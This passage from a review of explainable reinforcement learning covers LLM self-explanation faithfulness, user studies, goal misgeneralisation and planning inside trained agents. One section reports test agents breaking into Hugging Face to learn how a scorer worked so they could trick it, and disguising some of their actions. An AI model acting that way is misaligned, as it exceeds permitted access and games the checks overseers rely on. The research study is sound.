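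1. It splits the draft into separate claims about the policy, such as "the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron".
2. It looks at the support for each claim and marks those that rest only on rough estimates or on the language model's general knowledge.
3. For each marked claim, it plans up to three tests whose results could contradict it. For the pickaxe, it could remove the iron from the situation.
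4. It runs the policy on the edited situation. If the agent still makes the pickaxe without any iron around, this counts against the claim.

The language model then writes the final explanation. It keeps the claims that passed the tests, removes or rewrites those that failed, and omits or qualifies those with inconclusive results.

To score an explanation, Kim and colleagues have another language model derive five predictions from it. Each prediction consists of a change to the situation and the action that the agent should then take. The researchers make the change, run the policy and count how many predictions come true. These are the average scores for 41 questions about the three policies:

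| How the explanation was made | Share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 |
| Language model with tools, no check | 0.17 |
| The same, but the model reconsiders its draft | 0.18 |
| Raw output of the tools, no language model | 0.20 |
| Language model with tools, claims tested on the agent | 0.46 |

The check raised scores most on "why" questions, from 0.13 to 0.54. Fluency was almost the same without the check (0.99) as with it (0.97), so a user could not have recognised the worse explanations by their style.

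Asking the language model to reconsider its draft barely improved it. When Kim and colleagues applied both treatments to identical drafts, testing the claims gave better results than reconsidering them in 34 of the 41 cases. This is good evidence that the improvement from testing didn't come from the extra round of writing. They didn't try a version that runs the agent just as often without targeting particular claims, so it is unclear how much the improvement depended on choosing the right tests.

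The score of 0.46 isn't the proportion of true statements, and explanations that make a few simple claims may lead to easier predictions than those that describe a broad strategy. The check and the score both involve running the agent on edited situations, so the program can test its explanations on the same kind of question that the researchers later use to score them. No people took part, so we don't know whether the better explanations would help anyone. The check also more than doubles the text that the language model has to process.

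Such scores can be misleading on familiar tasks. Another experiment used three standard datasets, including one about diabetes. A language model with no tools and no information about the classifiers it was explaining scored 0.74, slightly above the full program's 0.70. (Guessing would give 0.5.) Kim and colleagues think it could often guess the classifiers' behaviour from general knowledge, since a classifier trained to predict diabetes will usually respond to glucose levels.

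Editing the situation works only if the agent can observe the change. The fork robot observes only its position, so the robot that likes puddles would still take the long road if we removed the puddle, just as the original robot would ignore new rails on the bridge. The program would then reject the claim that the robot goes that way for the puddle, even though the puddle is the main reason its value for the long road is so high. A claim can also pass the test and still leave the agent's purpose unclear. If an agent stops making the pickaxe when the iron disappears, its choice depends on iron, but we would need a further test to tell whether it wants the iron as a step towards diamonds or merely as another item to collect.

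### Agents that explain themselves

Many language models have themselves been trained with reinforcement learning, and companies increasingly use them as agents. We can ask such an agent why it did something, and its answer may draw on information about itself that an outside narrator can't get. But its training may have taught it to give reasons that people like, much as the *Frogger* program learned to sound like a player.

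Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a language model's explanations of its answers help an observer predict what it will do next. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, or whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Each model gave an answer and explained it. A second language model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer a question that differed in at most two details.

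The predictor always knew the original answer, and it guessed once with the explanation and once without. If A stands for the proportion of correct guesses, the score is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG is short for normalized simulatability gain. Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. It has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%. An explanation gets no credit for behaviour that the predictor could have guessed without it, which deals with the problem of the diabetes classifier.

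Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, across 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, which means the predictors guessed correctly about 4 to 11 percentage points more often. In the best cases, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictor's mistakes. The conclusions held when the predictors read the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users.

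The NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 43% for questions about diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas, and for some models on some datasets the explanations had no measurable benefit or made the predictions worse. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This rate was highest for the smallest models and between 6% and 9% for most of the leading ones.

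In one of these cases, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on. It explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men, though an observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

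For predictions of income, explanations were more often misleading when the two questions differed in education or occupation than when they differed in sex or race, which suggests that the models weren't usually hiding a bias. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the information that matters most. Inconsistent answers also account for some of the errors, since nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 78%. The actual NSG was 36%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

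To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. A model's own explanation was better in all five families, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making. But the advantage is small, since about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from another model, which had no more access to the first model's reasons than the predictor did. Most of the benefit may come from a sensible discussion of the question rather than from self-knowledge.

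These models answered single questions and had no obvious incentive to mislead anyone. When an agent acts for days, its written reasons can matter much more and be harder to check.

### Working out a motive from an agent's records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated why on behalf of the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. The evidence came from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The agents'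 behavior also fits this motive. They already had a way to generate the answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. This comes close to the test by Ward and colleagues, which checks whether an agent would still act if an outcome were guaranteed. The agents carried on when they already had the answers, so they can't have been after the answers alone. The scorer never actually read the transcripts, so nobody could have worked out the agents' motive from the real scoring rules. The conclusion has several weaknesses. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's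 bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called their analysis "very credulous". The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised, although the cases the investigators found were only small trials.

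## Do people understand agents better with these explanations?

Even a faithful explanation helps only if people can use it, and researchers disagree about how to test this. Gyevnar and Towers name the usual approach as the problem in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025): most studies ask participants for opinions, such as how satisfied or confident they feel. They recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation instead. At the fork, the common measures would look like this:

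| Measure | Question for the participant | How to do well without understanding the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which of these two explanations do you like better? | There is no wrong answer |
| Satisfaction or trust | How well do you understand the robot, from 1 to 5? | There is no wrong answer |
| Prediction | Which way will it go next time? | Remember that it took the long road last time |
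| Goal identification | Was it trained to avoid falls or to drive through puddles? | Assume that it was trained to do something sensible |

Predictions of an agent's actions are easy to score, because researchers only have to run the policy. But Gyevnar and Towers point out that the next action may be easy to guess, and that one action reveals little about a task of a thousand steps. The explanation also can't mention the next action without giving away the answer. To test goal identification, researchers have to train several agents with different rewards, which takes more work.

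The 82-person pilot by van der Waa and colleagues measured preference, and Madumal and colleagues measured prediction. In the model-reconciliation study, participants judged whether a plan was the best one. These tasks are too different for their results to be simply combined.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

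The reward bars showed the agent's Q-values for six types of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort. A *saliency map* is an image of the agent's input in which the parts that most affect its output are brightest. To make one, the researchers changed one property of an object, for example by altering its health by 30% or turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the agent's values changed. The map shows that an object affects the agent's values, but not whether the agent is trying to attack or protect it.

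One group saw the bars, one saw the maps, one saw both and one saw neither. Participants had up to two hours for 14 of the agent's decisions. They predicted which target the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they wrote a description of how the agent made its decisions, which the researchers graded.

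Participants who had seen both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither (p = .005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. But the grades may partly reflect wording that participants had been given. One of the four main points in the grading scheme was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who made this point, 36 had seen the bars.

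Something less obvious that a few participants noticed is better evidence that the bars helped. The agent expected heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking an enemy, although after training it never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no other option. It had learned with Sarsa, so its values still reflected the random attacks it had made while exploring. Only eight participants noticed this mistaken expectation, and all eight had seen the bars. They could hardly have learned of it from the agent's behaviour. Still, about half of all participants had seen the bars, and most of that half missed it too.

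The maps also helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 participants who wrote this, 10 had seen the maps.

The explanations did not reliably improve predictions. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and no group got better over the 14 decisions. In four situations, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for improvement. In another, 77% of all participants wrongly expected the agent to attack a tank that was threatening an ally. Most of those who predicted correctly had seen the bars. But in three situations, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. One participant with neither explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while people with both tried to take everything into account. The group with both explanations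 also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### Working out what the agent prefers

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined reward bars with *policy summaries*, which show the agent in a small selection of situations. They selected situations either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, a program that picks those where the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected reward. Participants saw one of these selections, either as short videos or as still images with reward bars. For pairs of rewards, they then judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent.

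The study had 127 participants for a driving task and 159 for the video game *Ms. Pacman*, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Reward bars significantly improved participants' answers in both. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in *Ms. Pacman*, and adding it to the bars did not significantly improve answers overall, though it seemed to help when an agent's preferences were close. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with both kinds of explanation judged it correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars on randomly chosen situations and 18% for videos of such situations.

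Septon and colleagues suspect that their task favored reward bars because it tested participants on the quantities the bars display. The problem is greater in *Ms. Pacman*, where the maze contains so many dots that the size of each reward doesn't show what an agent will prefer. The researchers instead determined the correct answers by watching the agents play and looking at their Q-values, some of which the bars also showed to participants. The study therefore shows that people can read the bars, but it is weaker evidence that the bars describe the agent's goals.

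Another way to explain a preference is to show the outcome of the action the agent didn't take. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) did this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, using videos of the driving task. Their program, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action once and then lets it follow its policy for seven more steps. The video shows this alternative as a red rectangle that moves away from the real car.

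In the first of two studies, each of 115 participants saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 participants saw all three kinds, except for the plain summary. The scores are the proportion of correct answers about which reward an agent preferred:

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's behaviour only | 0.31 | – |
| Outcomes of both actions (COViz) | 0.42 | 0.40 |
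| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Outcomes and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination did significantly better than either part in both studies. This makes sense because the videos show the events that produce the rewards in the bars. It is less clear how the other scores compare with guessing. Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than random, but their sample question offers two answers, so guessing would score 0.5.

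Participants' opinions of the explanations did not match their performance with them. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, although it had worked best, and 28 ranked the videos alone first, although they had produced the fewest correct answers. In the first study, the people who saw only the summary gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, and had the lowest proportion of correct answers, though the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant.

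### A comparison can be harder to follow

People often ask for comparisons, so it seems natural to explain a policy by how it differs from a familiar one. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this in a maze. Participants first memorised the policy of a player called Alice, who moves up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then read decision trees describing another player and predicted that player's next move. A complete tree gave the player's action in every case, while a contrastive tree sometimes gave only "same as Alice".

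People never did significantly better with contrastive trees than with complete ones. They answered faster with complete trees when both trees were large and when the complete tree was smaller. When the contrastive tree was smaller, speed did not differ significantly, so the effort of recalling Alice's policy may have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter text. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%, with no significant differences.

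These results suggest that an explanation shouldn't depend on an alternative the user has to memorise first. Comparing the two routes may still be a good answer to "why not the bridge?", because a user who asks that already has the bridge in mind. The results also concern descriptions of whole policies, and those policies were randomly generated rules rather than trained agents.

### Which goal is this agent pursuing?

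The most direct test of whether people can tell what an agent is trying to do comes from Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* ("XRL" stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pacman* with different rewards:

- **Eat Dots:** 1 point for every dot.
- **Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts:** 1 point for every energy pill, which lets the player eat ghosts for a while, and 1 point for every ghost.
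- **Survive:** half a point for every step without losing a life.
- **Lose a Life:** minus half a point for every step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each participant saw a situation from the game together with an explanation of one agent's behaviour and had to say which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, and then rated how well each kind had helped them understand the agent's goal:

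| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct goals | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training episode | A video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | A text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
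| Saliency map | An image of what most influences the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants identified each of the four goals clearly more often than chance (25%) only when they saw the videos. With the videos, 44 of the 100 participants identified at least three goals. With the other explanations, between 5 and 9 did, and about 5 would have by guessing.

The videos succeeded by showing more of the agent's behaviour, from which participants could infer the goal. They don't show the agent's values or expectations. The study had no group that simply watched the agents play, so we can't tell whether the videos work better than ordinary observation. The videos worked less well when strategies overlapped. An agent that eats dots will run into energy pills too, and participants mistook Eat Dots for Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts more often than they identified it correctly.

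The result for predicted rewards depends heavily on one goal. With this explanation, participants identified Lose a Life 50.5% of the time and the other three goals about 30% of the time on average. Towers and colleagues attribute the difference to the sign of the rewards. Lose a Life was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus sign. To distinguish the other goals, they had to work out which one would produce rewards of that size and frequency, such as half a point at every step for Survive.

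The minus sign depends on how the researchers wrote the rewards. They could have trained the surviving agent by deducting a point for each lost life, and the other agent by awarding a point for each. Both agents would have had much the same reasons to stay alive or to die, but the surviving agent would have expected negative rewards and the other positive ones. A participant who relied on the sign would have confused the two. We can therefore conclude from the 50.5% result that people can use a simple cue, but not that they understood what the agent expected to happen.

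When participants were given the description of the next action, they did best on Survive, at 46.5%. But they also chose Survive most often, 144 times out of 400, and chose Lose a Life only 86 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than to die. If so, a vague explanation will lead people to assume a sensible purpose, which is a serious weakness when they are looking for an agent that has gone wrong.

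Saliency maps seem to have misled people consistently. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. For instance, when the agent was trying to lose a life, participants most often thought it was eating dots. To infer a goal from a map, a person has to assume that the network attends to the same things as a human player with that goal, and apparently it did not.

### Confidence without accuracy

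Participants in the *Ms. Pacman* study also rated their confidence in every answer. They were confident or very confident about 54% of their answers, but only 38% of those were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy for the videos, but participants who were very confident about descriptions of the next action were right only 21% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

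Ratings of understanding were also a poor guide to accuracy. Explanations that stated the agent's next action were rated almost as high as the videos (3.50 against 3.56) but led to far fewer correct answers. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and people may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the agent. Predicted rewards received the lowest rating but led to the second-highest accuracy.

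A similar gap appears with language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Explanations can also help people understand an agent without satisfying them. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested edited images of a game that showed what would have to change for the agent to act differently. The images helped participants recognise the agents' strategies, but participants were dissatisfied with them, and some complained about visual errors. Recognising the strategies also did not help participants choose the right agent for a task.

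Studies that report only ratings are therefore hard to interpret. The eight experienced players who tested Zhang and colleagues' causal graphs rated the graphs for individual situations 4.63 out of 5 on average for helping them understand the agents. The players' correct predictions are much better evidence of understanding than this rating.

People may also need explanations to be almost perfectly accurate before they can learn from them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which did not involve reinforcement learning, gave participants explanations that were correct 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the time and asked them to predict an AI's decisions. During 20 practice rounds with feedback, only the group with fully correct explanations clearly did better than chance. If this also holds for agents, a model that imitates an agent's policy correctly 85% of the time might teach users very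 little.

### Finding faults and working together

Some recent studies give participants a practical task. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked 70 people to find out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee after an object in its surroundings was removed, moved or blocked. All participants saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw generated images of what the robot would have needed to see to take the right action. The researchers made these images with a network trained to infer, from an action and a desired result, the situation that should have come before.

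Participants who saw the images identified the causes significantly more accurately. They were also more satisfied, trusted the robot more and found the task less demanding. These results support the idea that showing people what an agent expected can help them, but the task suited this kind of explanation unusually well. The researchers had deliberately trained the robot in one fixed layout, so the expected scene differed from the real one mainly in the object that someone had tampered with, and participants could find the fault by comparing two pictures.

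Explanations seem to be harder to use while people are busy. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, had 38 people cook with an agent in *Overcooked*. One part of the agent chooses a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another part carries it out. Some participants received text or speech announcements of the current subtask, which directed the agent's movements. The announcements did not significantly improve the teams' performance, though many participants were experienced gamers who may not have needed them.

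Spoken announcements also weakened the bond that participants felt with the agent, while text did not. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a voice makes people expect a partner, which this agent could not be. It chose its subtask again at every step, so it might drop one before finishing. "I'm getting an onion" was true when the agent announced it, but the agent wasn't making the small commitment that a human cook would make by saying so.

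In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 21 people answered questions about which tasks a team of agents would carry out. They did better with the new explanations, which separated what was certain to happen from what was only possible, than with an older kind. These participants could read without having to act at the same time, which may partly explain the different result.

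### What small games and crowd workers can show

Small games make these experiments possible because researchers can train several agents with known rewards and keep everything else the same. The games also make the explanations unusually simple. The driving agents had three types of positive reward, which fit on one chart, whereas a real delivery robot might have dozens. Anderson and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for more complex games.

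Most participants were recruited online and had a few minutes to learn the game and the explanation. Half of those in the goal-identification study finished all 16 questions and the ratings within about 14 minutes, and several commented that the task or the explanations had confused them. Towers and colleagues regret not including attention checks. In the maze study, Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of 87 people for failing the practice questions twice, so their results describe people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees.

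A poor result from such a group doesn't show that the explanation would be useless to an engineer with a week of practice. Predicted rewards in particular might become much more informative to someone who had learned the usual patterns. A good result is more encouraging, but only for the task participants performed. Reading a preference off a chart is easier than noticing an unexpected one, as shown by how few people spotted the misplaced fear of harming allies.

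Goal identification is also limited because the correct answer is the reward the researchers used in training, which may differ from the goal the agent learned. If the Eat Dots agent had instead learned to follow a fixed route through the maze, a participant who recognised this could not have chosen it from the list, and the study would still have counted "Eat Dots" as correct.

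## Do the ascribed intentions match what the policy has learned?

Suppose a neural network picks the fork robot's direction from camera images. If the long road was on the right throughout training, the network may have learned to avoid the dangerous bridge, or it may only have learned to turn right. With either policy, the robot would have made the same trips and earned the same rewards. In both cases, a reward difference explanation could list +2 for delivery and +2 for fall, a belief map could contain the same visits, and a simulation of the training layout would end at the same door.

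The robots behave differently only after we swap the two routes. The first turns left and takes the long road. The second turns right, drives competently onto the bridge and falls off on one trip in five. If its Q-values are also tied to the right-hand side, its explanation will still describe turning right as free of risk.

The second robot is a case of goal misgeneralisation, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) was the first to demonstrate in experiments. The paper distinguishes this from a failure of capability, where the robot does nothing sensible and might, for example, drive into a wall when the routes change places. A robot with the wrong goal still pursues that goal with all its skill.

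### The coin at the end of the level

The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin comes from these experiments. The game generates its levels automatically, and the agent's only reward is 10 points for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always next to the wall at the end of the level, but the levels otherwise varied too much for the agent to succeed by memorising moves.

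Langosco and colleagues then trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it more often helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. A small amount of variety therefore helped when it separated the coin from the end of the level, although great variety in everything else had not. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese near the top right corner, it kept relying on the location until the area in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

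*CoinRun* (2023) tries a different remedy, in which the agent keeps learning in the changed levels without any information about reward there. The paper reports that this agent generalised correctly, but the remedy requires access to the changed levels.

Besides position, an agent can mistake an object's colour or a means of earning reward for its goal. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned more about the colour than the shape. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible, and "it collects keys in order to open chests" would have explained everything the agent did. But when there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent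 still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such substitutes when they are easier to learn than the real goal or bring more frequent feedback. Keys, for example, bring more frequent feedback than chests. They also acknowledge that other goals could explain the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for instance, might have been trying to reach the wall rather than to move right.

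### An actor and a critic with different goals

To find out, the researchers examined the agent's actor and critic separately. The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic valued the position just before the wall most highly.

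We could therefore explain the same run in three ways. The designer's reward suggests that the agent wanted the coin, the critic suggests that it wanted the wall, and its behaviour suggests that it wanted to go right. Although the critic had helped to train this actor, its estimates were a poor guide to what the actor would do beyond the wall. This is a serious problem for methods that explain actor-critic agents by splitting up the critic's estimates. Even when a critic has learned the right values, the actor may still have learned the wrong goal.

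These results are relevant to a dispute about whether trained agents pursue reward. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that they generally don't. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, and that we have no reason to assume the trained agent seeks reward. The argument applies well to actor-critic agents, since a trained actor neither receives reward nor uses the critic.

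An agent that chooses by its Q-values arguably does pursue something close to reward, since it picks the action with the highest estimated reward. But those estimates can depend on the wrong feature of the environment. If a network predicts 5 for the right-hand route regardless of what is there, the robot maximises its predicted reward and still takes the worse route at the swapped fork.

The reply is stronger for agents that plan explicitly. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuZero, which searches a model of its environment for the actions with the best predicted long-term consequences. If those predictions include reward, the search selects actions for their predicted reward. An actor might also learn to carry out its own search without being designed to, but finding out whether it has requires examining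 its network.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Bush and colleagues looked for such a search in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no explicit model of the game.

For every square of the board, they asked from which direction the agent will next step onto it and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either question. To see whether the network stored the answers, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of a network's activations (the numbers it calculates on the way to its output). Probes trained on the activations for a single square did far better than probes trained on the board itself. The answers must therefore have come mainly from the network,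 since such a simple probe could not compute them from the board.

Together, the answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent replaced some that turned out to be blocked. The decoded plans became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

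A plan that we can decode might still play no part in the agent's choices. The researchers therefore designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the range of results for the network's three layers:

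| Plan edited | Success with the probes' patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent will walk | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Where it will push a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

In the examples shown, the decoded plan also changed to the long route, which suggests that the edits worked by changing the plan. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

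Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar Sokoban agent and didn't need probes to read the agent's plan. The network is organised in *channels*, each with one number for every square of the board. In many channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed in a particular direction, or that the agent will walk that way. The researchers identified 59 channels that held the plan. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the agent's success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

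Edits to these channels also changed the agent's next action more reliably than edits based on probes. For box routes, channel edits succeeded 86% of the time and probe-based edits 83%. For the agent's own route, the rates were 53% and 21%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict an agent's behaviour well while relying partly on channels that don't produce it.

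They could also see from the network's weights how the plan develops. Some weights extend a route by a square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a route and erase it. If a box could go in two directions, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect the box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make it take the longer of two routes. The numbers in the plan channels don't fall as a route gets longer. Because the reward for this task includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, it seems natural to explain that the agent takes a short route to save steps. That explanation would predict most of the agent's choices, but it wouldn't describe how the agent makes them.

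The critic could easily hide this difference. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which describes the network's training, reports that the policy and the critic are separate outputs of the same layers. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the critic estimates a route's time penalty by counting the active squares in the plan. If so, a reward decomposition of the critic could include an accurate time penalty even though the planning process never uses that penalty to compare routes.

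They conclude that the agent is a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned program that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The evidence is unusually good because it includes the plan, the weights that construct it and the effects of changing it. But in Sokoban the whole board is visible and every move has a predictable result. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and another kind of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

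### Moving a maze agent's target

A network can also contain parts of several goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the maze's top right corner.

In about 5,000 new mazes, the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of them. Using only three distances in the maze, the researchers could predict with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when they took the length of the path into account. It tends to head for the corner unless there is cheese nearby, so "it wants the cheese" and "it wants the corner" are both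 poor descriptions.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. To test their effect, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork in its path changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

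Next, the researchers moved the agent's target directly by setting one activation in one channel, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But they couldn't send it everywhere, and it was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner. To measure this, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities for each step on the way to the chosen square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

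These edits may have changed where the agent registered the cheese rather than what it wanted. In another experiment, the researchers calculated how the agent's activations differ with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted that difference. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if it could no longer see it. Adding the difference did not have the opposite effect, which one might expect if the difference controlled the strength of a desire. Similarly, an edit that sends the fork robot over the bridge might make it indifferent to falls or might make it mistake the bridge for the road.

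### A language model with an imperfect map

The same distinction between goals and beliefs matters when an agent fails. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids written as text. The model could see the whole grid and reasoned in writing before each move.

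The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as it would have if the model had followed a rule like "turn right". When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Where two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Its instructions stated the goal correctly, but an explanation based only on them would miss its tendency to collect useless keys.

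The researchers then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The reconstruction was rough, with about 70% of the squares correct and the model and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

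This is the right comparison, for the same reason that we judged the robot with the ten unlucky crossings by its own estimate of the risk. But the 58% needs a baseline. The model can move in only four directions, and two are often equally good, so some mistakes would fit even an unrelated map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%), so the reconstruction must leave out information that the model used.

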